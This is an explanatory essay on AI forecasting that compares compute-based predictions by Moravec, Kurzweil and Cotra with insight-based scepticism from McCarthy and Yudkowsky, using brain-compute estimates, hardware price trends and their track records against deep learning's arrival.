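# Forecasting AI from computing power or from insight: who anticipated deep learning

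## What the two sides were trying to predict

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern the year in which machines will match people at nearly all intellectual work. Since the 1970s, two schools have disagreed about whether anyone can predict that year. Compute forecasters estimate how much calculation a human-level mind needs, usually by studying the brain, and then extend the historical growth of computing until an affordable machine can do that much. Insight theorists hold that human-level AI requires an understanding of how intelligence works that no one yet has, and that trends in computer speed can't be used to predict when someone will reach it.

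For decades there was little evidence to settle the matter. Then, from about 2012, researchers had a series of successes with deep learning, which means training large neural networks on large amounts of data. People could then ask which forecasters had anticipated those successes.

The forecasters were predicting different events. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about robots that could do what people do. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave AI its name, wrote about human-level intelligence. More recent writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A machine could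 qualify as AGI some years before it transformed an economy, so two forecasts may differ partly because they are based on different definitions.

### Compute as a speed and as a total

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of research for Open Philanthropy, defines a floating-point operation as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP is the total number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second, like the distance a car has driven and its speed. A reader who mixes them up will misread most of the forecasts.

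The brain's computing power is an example of a speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters for estimates this rough. Carlsmith, relying mostly on counts of neurons and synapses, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and treated 10^13 to 10^17 as a reasonable range. He also noted that a V100, a graphics chip then costing about $10,000, could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s. One chip could therefore already match Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, though nobody considered the chip intelligent.

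Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, took a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to the company's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Dividing that total by the speed of the hardware gives the training time. A single V100 at full speed would have needed about 3 billion seconds, or a century, and a thousand of them would have needed five weeks. Real chips run well below their top speed, so the true times are longer. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times GPT-3's total, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

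### Moore's law and the price of compute

To turn a quantity of compute into a date, a forecaster has to know how quickly compute gets cheaper. The best-known trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the most economical number of components on a chip, then 50, was doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, and the cost of each component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years. In 1975 Moore lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law.

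Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but forecasting AI from computing power requires a measure of calculation per dollar, which has followed a similar but separate path. Moravec estimated that the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or doubled about every two years. For graphics chips, which most AI now runs on, the research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU price-performance* that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. A later Epoch AI analysis weighted AI chips by how much buyers spent on them and found a doubling every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, though the growth came in spurts, with almost none until the middle of 2024.

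Because computing power doubles steadily, the method can tolerate fairly large errors in estimates of the brain's computing power. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, underestimating the brain by a factor of ten moves the predicted date by only about seven years, since ten is a little over three doublings. But the range Carlsmith thought reasonable, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans a factor of ten thousand, or nearly 27 years at the same rate.

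Compute also depends on spending. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the calculation each dollar buys. A forecaster who gets chip prices right can still be badly wrong about how much compute goes into AI, because a company can decide to spend a hundred times more, which would increase compute far faster than falling prices alone.

### Neural networks, training and inference

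Programmers traditionally wrote explicit rules for computers to follow. In deep learning, they instead build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer. An adjustable number called a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. A network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, and GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them.

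Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the output is useless. Training means giving the network an example, measuring the error in its output, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This procedure is called gradient descent, by analogy with walking downhill. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the change in the error when that parameter changes a little. Developers repeat the step over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the network forms features during training that nobody wrote into it. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces.

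GPT-3's total follows from this procedure. Its developers trained it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over 300 billion tokens of text. For each prediction, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the slopes takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

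Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes very little compute per use compared with training. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their main training run and from letting them calculate for longer during use. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference year. If a laboratory uses three times as much compute as last year, and its methods need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

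Moravec's figure for the brain is an estimate for inference, because it concerns the speed at which a finished mind would run. Carlsmith pointed out that developers also need hardware to train an AI system, which involves running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, played about 5 million games of Go in training. Carlsmith also noted that training turns compute and data into software that people would not have known how to write. If training works well enough, a developer can use compute to get some of what insight theorists expected to come only from understanding.

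### What each side claimed

Compute forecasters thought the arrival of intelligent machines was "paced by the growth of computing power", as Moravec wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. Carlsmith observed that both Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the other well-known forecaster of this kind, recognised that software was a separate problem. They thought good software tended to follow once researchers had machines that could run it. Moravec's examples included programs that read printed text. On computers of 10 MIPS, these relied on detectors for parts of letters that programmers had built by hand; once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The AI researcher Rich Sutton generalised the point in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that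 rely on human knowledge of the problem, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

Insight theorists regard the hardware as the easy part. McCarthy wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He said most AI researchers believed that the field needed new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. He gave his estimate in slides from 2004 as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made the argument more precise in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the timing of AGI depends on three things: the computing power available, the progress of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and the amount of computing power that AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters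 can graph the computing power available, but Yudkowsky thought they knew almost nothing about how much AGI requires, and that ignorance of any one of the three was enough to invalidate a predicted date.

The dispute fits into one inequality. Let C(t) be the compute available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the compute that AGI requires given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

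C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Both sides broadly accept that C grows and that people will eventually build human-level AI. They disagree about R. A compute forecaster estimates R from a biological quantity, called a biological anchor, and assumes that R stays near that value or falls at a steady, measurable rate. An insight theorist expects R to be unreachably large with the wrong ideas and perhaps quite small with the right ones, and to drop suddenly after a discovery whose date nobody can predict. If R behaves that way, even a very precise estimate of C does not help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

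### Four questions for scoring a forecast

A date for AGI bundles several predictions together, and errors in them can cancel out. A forecaster might expect too little hardware, underrate the amount that AGI requires by a similar factor, and land on a good date by luck. Four questions separate the parts:

1. Did the forecaster foresee how much hardware there would be?
2. Did they foresee the method, large neural networks trained on data?
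3. Did they foresee that more compute would buy more ability?
4. Did they get the date right?

Hardware includes chip prices, spending and the amount of compute that developers put into AI. Someone who predicted chip prices but not spending deserves part of the credit.

A forecaster counts as right about method if they expected trained neural networks to be the main route to AI. A passing remark that such networks might work is too weak. McCarthy, for example, wrote in his slides that approaches that imitate biology, including neural networks, "should work eventually" but would have to become more general. He thought the rival approach, engineering based on studying the problems the world presents, was ahead.

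The question of whether more compute produces more ability is easily confused with the much stronger claim that compute alone is sufficient for AGI. In his slides, McCarthy asked whether more of the same, such as a thousandfold gain in computer speed or bigger neural networks, would produce human-level AI, and answered no. That answer could be correct even if bigger networks turned out to be far more capable than small ones. McCarthy also granted that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by using enormous amounts of calculation in place of understanding, though he counted this as a sign of how little their designers understood. The two sides disagree about whether adding compute improves ability across many kinds of task, with roughly the same method each time. Researchers have since measured the relationship in formulas known as scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error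 to its size, data and compute.

Dates are the hardest part to score fairly. A prediction of "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" cannot fail, but it would have been little use to anyone making plans, so a refusal to name a date counts as no forecast rather than as a success. It is also too early to score a forecast for the 2050s, and in December 2026 we can only judge whether events are running ahead of it or behind.

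Cotra's 2020 report shows that a forecast can do very well on scaling and still give a doubtful date for AGI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that Cotra had been right to expect progress to come from more compute, and close to right about spending and the price of calculation. But he no longer found the report's central date for AGI, in the 2050s, plausible. He thought the main problem was that Cotra had set the rate of algorithmic progress much too low.

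## Moravec against McCarthy: raw computing power or better theory, 1974 to 1998

Moravec became interested in computing power because his own programs were slow. In the 1970s, as a Stanford student advised by McCarthy, he was trying to make a small vehicle steer itself past obstacles using a television camera. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he wrote that the program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. Often he couldn't tell whether a change had helped until the program had worked through tens of pictures, which took hours. Some ideas he thought were almost certain to help, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, would have stretched each test to days or weeks.

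McCarthy thought missing theory, rather than slow computers, was holding AI back. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy, his adviser, had jokingly said AI still needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

### A factor of a million

Moravec first wrote up his case in 1974 and set it out at length in a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He estimated in two ways that the computers in AI laboratories had about a millionth of the computing power of the human nervous system.

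Moravec based one estimate on eyesight. The human eye handles about ten images a second, and the optic nerve has a million fibres. He assumed that the visual part of the brain processes images as intensively as the retina, and judged it thick enough to hold a thousand layers of neurons, each performing one simple operation, such as detecting edges, on the whole image. That makes 10,000 operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec cut this factor to 100,000 because a computer can skip the parts of a picture that don't matter.

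The other estimate came from information theory. If a machine can move from its present state to any of N others in time t, Moravec defined its computing power, in bits per second, as

power = log₂ N / t.

In a millionth of a second, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That comes to 27 million bits per second, which Moravec lowered to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. That is nearly 5 million times the PDP-10's rate, though Moravec put the ratio at about a million. This method counts every switch of a neuron as useful work, which makes the estimate for the brain high, and by 1998 Moravec had turned against this kind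 of counting.

Moravec thought the gap could close in ten years. The price of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors in stoves and cars, and then the usual tenfold fall over the five years after that. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. After a thousandfold fall in price, the same power would cost $1 million. In the 1978 version he also supposed that software would keep pace, and predicted that if it did, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years.

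This forecast was badly wrong, and the lack of hardware alone was enough to make it fail. A million PDP-10s could do about a trillion instructions per second. Five years after the deadline, Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the Cray 2, a world-leading supercomputer, did a billion. Machines that did a trillion existed by 1998, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. In 2004 Moravec recalled the 1974 plan as an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars. That is roughly what a million small computers would have cost at 1970s prices, and far more than the $1 million in the 1976 essay.

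The essay's more lasting argument was a comparison with flight. Moravec wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" when an aircraft has too little power for its weight, as Samuel Langley's steam-powered one did. He argued that "with enough power anything will fly", even a shingle, and that engineers can work out the aerodynamics afterwards from their experience with bad aeroplanes.

Moravec thought fast computers were the quickest way to get the ideas AI needed, because researchers could try out crude schemes, see which ones worked, and use the results to come up with better ones. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, he believed that more compute, C, would make knowledge, K, grow faster. He had little patience with colleagues who wanted to find the laws of intelligence before building the machines. He wrote that space travel would be in a poor state if Goddard and von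 Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building anything.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's notes on the essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, are in a computer file dated 29 May 1976. He saw "no guarantee" that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted.

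Together, these remarks imply that a billion PDP-10s might not be enough for AI with the ideas of 1976, but that one might be enough with the right ideas. The compute AI requires could therefore vary by a factor of more than a billion, depending on what programmers know. Someone who believes this can still want faster computers, as McCarthy did, but can't use a graph of computer prices to predict when AI will arrive.

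McCarthy objected most sharply to Moravec's statement that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, which current machines were just too slow to run. He called this "simply false" and proposed a check. By Moravec's own figures, fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or less than two days. On the KL-10, a newer model, it would take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if Moravec really knew how to make a computer see by brute force, he should have been able to show it on a single picture.

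McCarthy's objection is a good one, since a faster computer doesn't help someone who has no program to run on it. But he was estimating the time for one run of a finished program. Finding that program by trial and error might take a thousand runs, which at 160,000 seconds each would take five years. Moravec had this complaint about his vehicle. Training a neural network requires far more runs, and in 1976 neither man estimated how much computing that would take.

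Hardware has since passed McCarthy's billion. A billion PDP-10s would do about 10^15 instructions per second, and a single data-centre chip now exceeds that when using low-precision numbers. But the AI systems that run on such chips differ from the hand-written programs that most of the field was working on in 1976, so their success doesn't show that McCarthy was wrong about those programs.

### From the retina to the brain

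By the 1990s Moravec was at Carnegie Mellon and had a better way of estimating the brain's speed. He compared the retina, a piece of nervous tissue that scientists understand fairly well, with computer programs that do the same job. The human retina has about 100 million neurons, but only a million fibres leave it for the brain. Each fibre reports whether there is an edge or some movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina updates these reports about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection. In his 1998 paper, Moravec multiplied these numbers:

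1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times that of the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The calculation has the advantage of not depending on how neurons work. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which the journal published with Moravec's replies, Paul Hughes argued that structures inside each neuron might also compute, raising the total at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what the whole retina achieves, which already reflects whatever happens inside its cells, unless the retina does something that no one yet suspects.

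Multiplying by 100,000 is the weak step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that a given volume of tissue uses about the same resources however it is divided into cells, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might compute unusually much or unusually little for its size. Vision is so important that evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely, which would make 10^14 too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and a part of the brain without those constraints might compute more in the same volume.

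Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, preferred to count neurons. He pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. He had this backwards, because a smaller multiplier gives a lower estimate, of 10^12 to 10^13 instructions per second. Sandberg's separate estimate was higher than Moravec's, at 10^16 instructions per second. He assumed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons each, and that each column connects to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. He also assumed that each link carries 100 signals per second and that each signal takes one instruction to handle.

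Moravec replied that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". Tissue might use many signals to produce a result that a program can reach in a few steps. Still, the estimates of 10^13, 10^14 and 10^16 all fall within the range that Carlsmith later thought reasonable. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, a difference of ten doublings. Moravec believed that computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s, which meant computers would close that gap in about ten years. At the older rate of a doubling every two years, they would take twenty.

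Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, which he had based on the retina. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the near-equal match as support for his estimate.

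The check is weak because no one had measured how much of the brain's computing power a chess player can use. Deep Blue had about a third of the brain's power if the brain does 10^13 instructions per second, and about a three-thousandth if it does 10^16. Someone could have made either fraction sound reasonable afterwards.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Many AI researchers scoffed at Moravec's dates. The field had been promising intelligent machines since the 1950s, and computers had improved enormously, but AI had not. Moravec replied that AI researchers had never used the improved computers. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly that of an insect's nervous system.

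The reason was a decline in spending on each machine, which Moravec traced in *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter of his next book. Defence funding after the launch of Sputnik gave researchers in the mid-1960s the use of $10 million supercomputers. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The growing number of researchers and the falling price of each machine cancelled out all the gains from better chips. When the price of a 1 MIPS personal computer reached $1,000 in 1990, there was no need for it to fall further, and the gains began to go into speed instead. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

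In those years computers began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country, whereas in the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room. In 1996 the program EQP, running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec thought faster computers had made these advances possible.

A single long stall followed by a burst of progress is weak evidence for a general law. Moravec had a longer record in chess, because computer companies liked the publicity and lent their best machines throughout the stall. Chess programs improved steadily from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion level in 1997, as the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-millionfold. Moravec acknowledged that a handful of good ideas had also been necessary, and that programmers had found them by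 trial and error.

### Limited by speed or by knowledge

Moravec's paper led the economist Robin Hanson to consider becoming "much more hopeful" about AI, but he asked whether its examples were representative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They chose problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew about the world. If they were right, progress on those problems would not necessarily follow computer speed, and Moravec had chosen examples that favored his argument.

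Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. Most human thought is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec granted that faster hardware might not speed up the acquisition of that knowledge. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a few researchers suddenly receiving 100 trillion operations per second. Under existing conditions, he still thought computer power determined the pace of progress.

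Moravec's own paper described a program that would have given him a better answer to Hanson, though he did not use it that way. Sphinx II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, could recognise several thousand words from almost any English speaker. It learned what each word sounds like from hundreds of hours of volunteers' recorded speech, rather than from descriptions written by programmers. When a program can learn from examples, a faster computer helps it acquire knowledge, so problems limited by knowledge become harder to separate from problems limited by speed.

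Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, pointed to the "5th generation" AI project, whose promoters had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would make but achieved little. He called speed only one necessary condition. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. He noted that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, whereas AI researchers' computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

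Hanson also asked why, if computing power sets the pace, we shouldn't fire most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in round numbers. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a computer of 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a million times more than that computer provides. A million is about 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one computer each succeed in year 20. If half of them are fired and the others get machines twice as fast, AI arrives in year 19, and with 125 researchers and eight times the power each, it arrives in year 17. Ten researchers, each with a $10 million supercomputer, would have enough power in year 14.

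In the model, money makes little difference compared with Moravec's assumed rate of progress. Giving each researcher a hundred times more computing power brings AI forward by only six years. The model also assumes that ten people can make all the discoveries that a thousand would have made. Moravec didn't believe this, because he thought AI would need a great deal of trial and error, and luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model therefore also needed a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers get from a given amount of computing. Moravec had no such formula, so although his curve could show when enough computing power would be affordable, the time needed to find the right programs was still a guess.

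### Which year Moravec predicted

Yudkowsky opened *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with an invented conversation in which Moravec says in 1988 that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". He used this as his first example of a method that fails, and several readers disputed it in the comments.

The claim rests on a passage about hardware. Moravec thought a humanlike machine needed 10 trillion operations per second. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky used the supercomputer date. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this reading uncharitable and thought Moravec had meant something between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The writer Gwern Branwen argued from the 1998 paper that Moravec treated cheap hardware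 as a precondition for properly beginning the research, and never committed himself to how long that research would take. Yudkowsky answered that by 1998 Moravec had had ten more years to revise his views. That is a fair point about the 1998 paper, but it doesn't settle what the book says.

The book gives a later date. According to a 1988 Kirkus review, it begins, "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." One section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, went through the book during the dispute and found that Moravec expected personal computers to have human-equivalent computing power in forty years and machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty. In *The Universal Robot*, published three years after the book, Moravec expected robots with most human abilities between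 2030 and 2040.

Moravec had stopped expecting AI to arrive as soon as the largest computer in the world was fast enough. Yudkowsky's reading would make sense for someone who did expect this. By Moravec's 2004 account, even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him by the mid-1980s. His reason, given in 1998, was that no one would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-level machines would make economic sense when their brains cost about $1,000.

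Moravec's memory of the book also differs slightly from its text. In 2004 he wrote that he had predicted 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, whereas the book gives a price of $1,000 by 2030. The two are compatible because he thought computing was getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, and at that rate a computer that costs $1,000 in 2030 would cost $10,000 in about 2023. His 2004 account doesn't mention the 2010 supercomputer.

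| Written | Speed needed, per second | When that speed would be affordable | When human-level machines would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, revised 1978 | about 10^12 | $1 million in about ten years | in about ten years, if software kept pace |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million before 2010; $1,000 by 2030 | common within fifty years |
| 1991 | 10^13 | in less than fifty years | 2030 to 2040 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | about $1,000 before 2030 | "around 2020" in a reply; within half a century in the paper |

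The 1976 and 1978 dates failed. So did "around 2020", which Moravec mentioned in passing while explaining why he wouldn't campaign for a crash programme. That date is also hard to reconcile with the half-century given in the paper he was defending. The dates he gave in print from 1988 onwards fall between 2028 and about 2050, and none of them has passed. He can fairly be criticised for naming so many of them, but he did not predict AI for 2010.

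### Learning machines, but not neural networks

Moravec was right about much of the method that would produce AI. He noticed that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so most of what a brain contains must come from learning. He thought robots would also come to learn most of what they contained. Their programs had once been a few hundred thousand bytes, all written by hand, but by 1998 they had grown to tens of millions of bytes, and most of their content came from examples.

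He also saw that machines have an advantage over animals, because every animal has to learn for itself, while a developer can train one machine and copy the result. Moravec expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, to process large sets of training data under human supervision. The factory would then copy the results into many robots with modest processors. This describes well how companies now train and distribute AI models. The ratio also holds up well. A thousand times 10^14 operations per second is the speed of the thousand V100 chips in the previous section, which could have trained GPT-3 in five weeks at full speed.

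Moravec predicted robots that would learn, but he didn't think they would use neural networks. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic. Each produced a few simple demonstrations, he wrote, and then bogged down on real problems. The learning robot he described for the 2010s would run a program offering several ways to do each step of a task, such as chopping beef with the left hand or the right, and each option would have a numerical weight. A "pain" signal after a collision would lower the weights of the robot's recent choices, and a "pleasure" signal after a success would raise them. Modern reinforcement learning also uses rewards and penalties, but Moravec's robot would choose between options that a programmer had written.

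Moravec still held this view in 1998. Replying to Sandberg, he wrote that designs "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior for robots. He reasoned that brains have to use shallow masses of very slow components, while a robot with a fast processor does not. McCarthy had objected in 1976 to the idea that computers should use neural nets because animals do, arguing that evolution can't reach every possible design, though he allowed that he might have misread Moravec. On neural nets, the two men were closer than their quarrel suggests.

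Moravec also expected intelligence to develop from the bottom up in robots, which would match lizards by about 2010 and later mice, monkeys and people. Programs that write and reason have come well before robots that can clean a house. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions, Branwen asked whether deep learning had combined Moravec's approach with the older tradition of symbolic reasoning or bypassed both.

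### What the brain's computing power costs now

Moravec's later hardware forecasts were much more accurate than his first. He had expected 10^13 operations per second to be available for $10 million before 2010. By his account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than that. He expected the same speed to cost $1,000 by 2030. Carlsmith put the price of a V100 at $10,000 for 10^14 operations per second, so $1,000 bought 10^13 by 2020, though only as a share of a larger chip. Branwen called the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate", though if anything it was about ten years too cautious.

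Moravec was much less accurate about spending. He assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap machines because no one would pay for expensive ones, although he allowed in 1998 that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power. He also left the cost of training out of his forecasts.

The 1998 target was 10^14 instructions per second in a home computer before 2030. The price of that speed in 2026 depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and neural networks tolerate them well. The V100 reached 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers but was about seven times slower with 32-bit numbers. If the price of calculation has kept halving every two and a half years since 2020, in line with Epoch AI's trend for graphics chips, 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits should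 cost a little under $2,000 in 2026.

Graphics cards for video games are cheaper still. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at a list price of $999, does about 1.1 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Reaching that speed with 32-bit numbers takes an RTX 5090, which had a list price of $1,999. Shops have often charged more, and the buyer still needs the rest of a computer, but Branwen put $1,000 of 1998 money at about $2,200 today. At 16-bit precision, then, computing power equal to Moravec's estimate for the brain costs between $1,000 and $2,000 at list prices, a few years before his deadline.

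## Kurzweil, Legg and other dates drawn from brain-sized computers, 1997 to 2011

Ray Kurzweil thought matching the brain would take a far more powerful computer than Moravec did, yet he expected that computer to become cheap sooner. Moravec wrote in 1998 that 10^14 instructions per second would cost about $1,000 before 2030. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil set the target 200 times higher and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. He was more optimistic because he believed the growth of computing was itself speeding up.

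Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by counting. He assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Moravec had rejected this kind of counting, and Kurzweil called the result "conservatively high". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the figure to 10^16 for a machine that does what each region of the brain does. He put a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection at 10^19.

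### A curve that bends upward

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic graph, steady doubling makes a straight line, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he thought it was doubling every year. Moore's law described only the last of the five technologies on the graph. He expected it to end by 2019 and another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over.

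He explained the curve as a feedback loop, which he set out in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

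These two equations make V and W grow exponentially. If N, the resources that people devote to computing, also grows exponentially, then dW/dt = c₂NV, and the growth rate keeps rising. The equations show how such a curve could arise, but they don't supply any dates. For those, Kurzweil fitted a formula to his twentieth-century data and extended it:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

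For 2023 the exponent is 16.03, so $1,000 should buy about 10^16 calculations per second. In the formula, that speed is doubling every eleven months by then, so Kurzweil could halve his estimate of the brain's computing speed between 2001 and 2005 and still give 2023 as the date. An error of a factor of ten in the estimate would move the date by only three years.

Kurzweil expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He predicted that the "singularity", when technological change would become too fast for people without artificial enhancement to keep up, would come in 2045.

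### What $1,000 bought in 2023

Actual prices fell much more slowly. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a graphics card launched in January 2023 at $799, does about 8 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 10^14 for $1,000. That matches Moravec's figure for the brain but is 1/200 of the speed Kurzweil had forecast in 2001. For 2026 his formula gives 10^17, about a thousand times the speed of the $999 RTX 5080. Kurzweil used constant dollars, so adjusting for inflation would cut both gaps by a little under half. If the price of calculation keeps halving every two and a half years, 2 × 10^16 operations per second will cost $1,000 in his constant dollars in about 2040.

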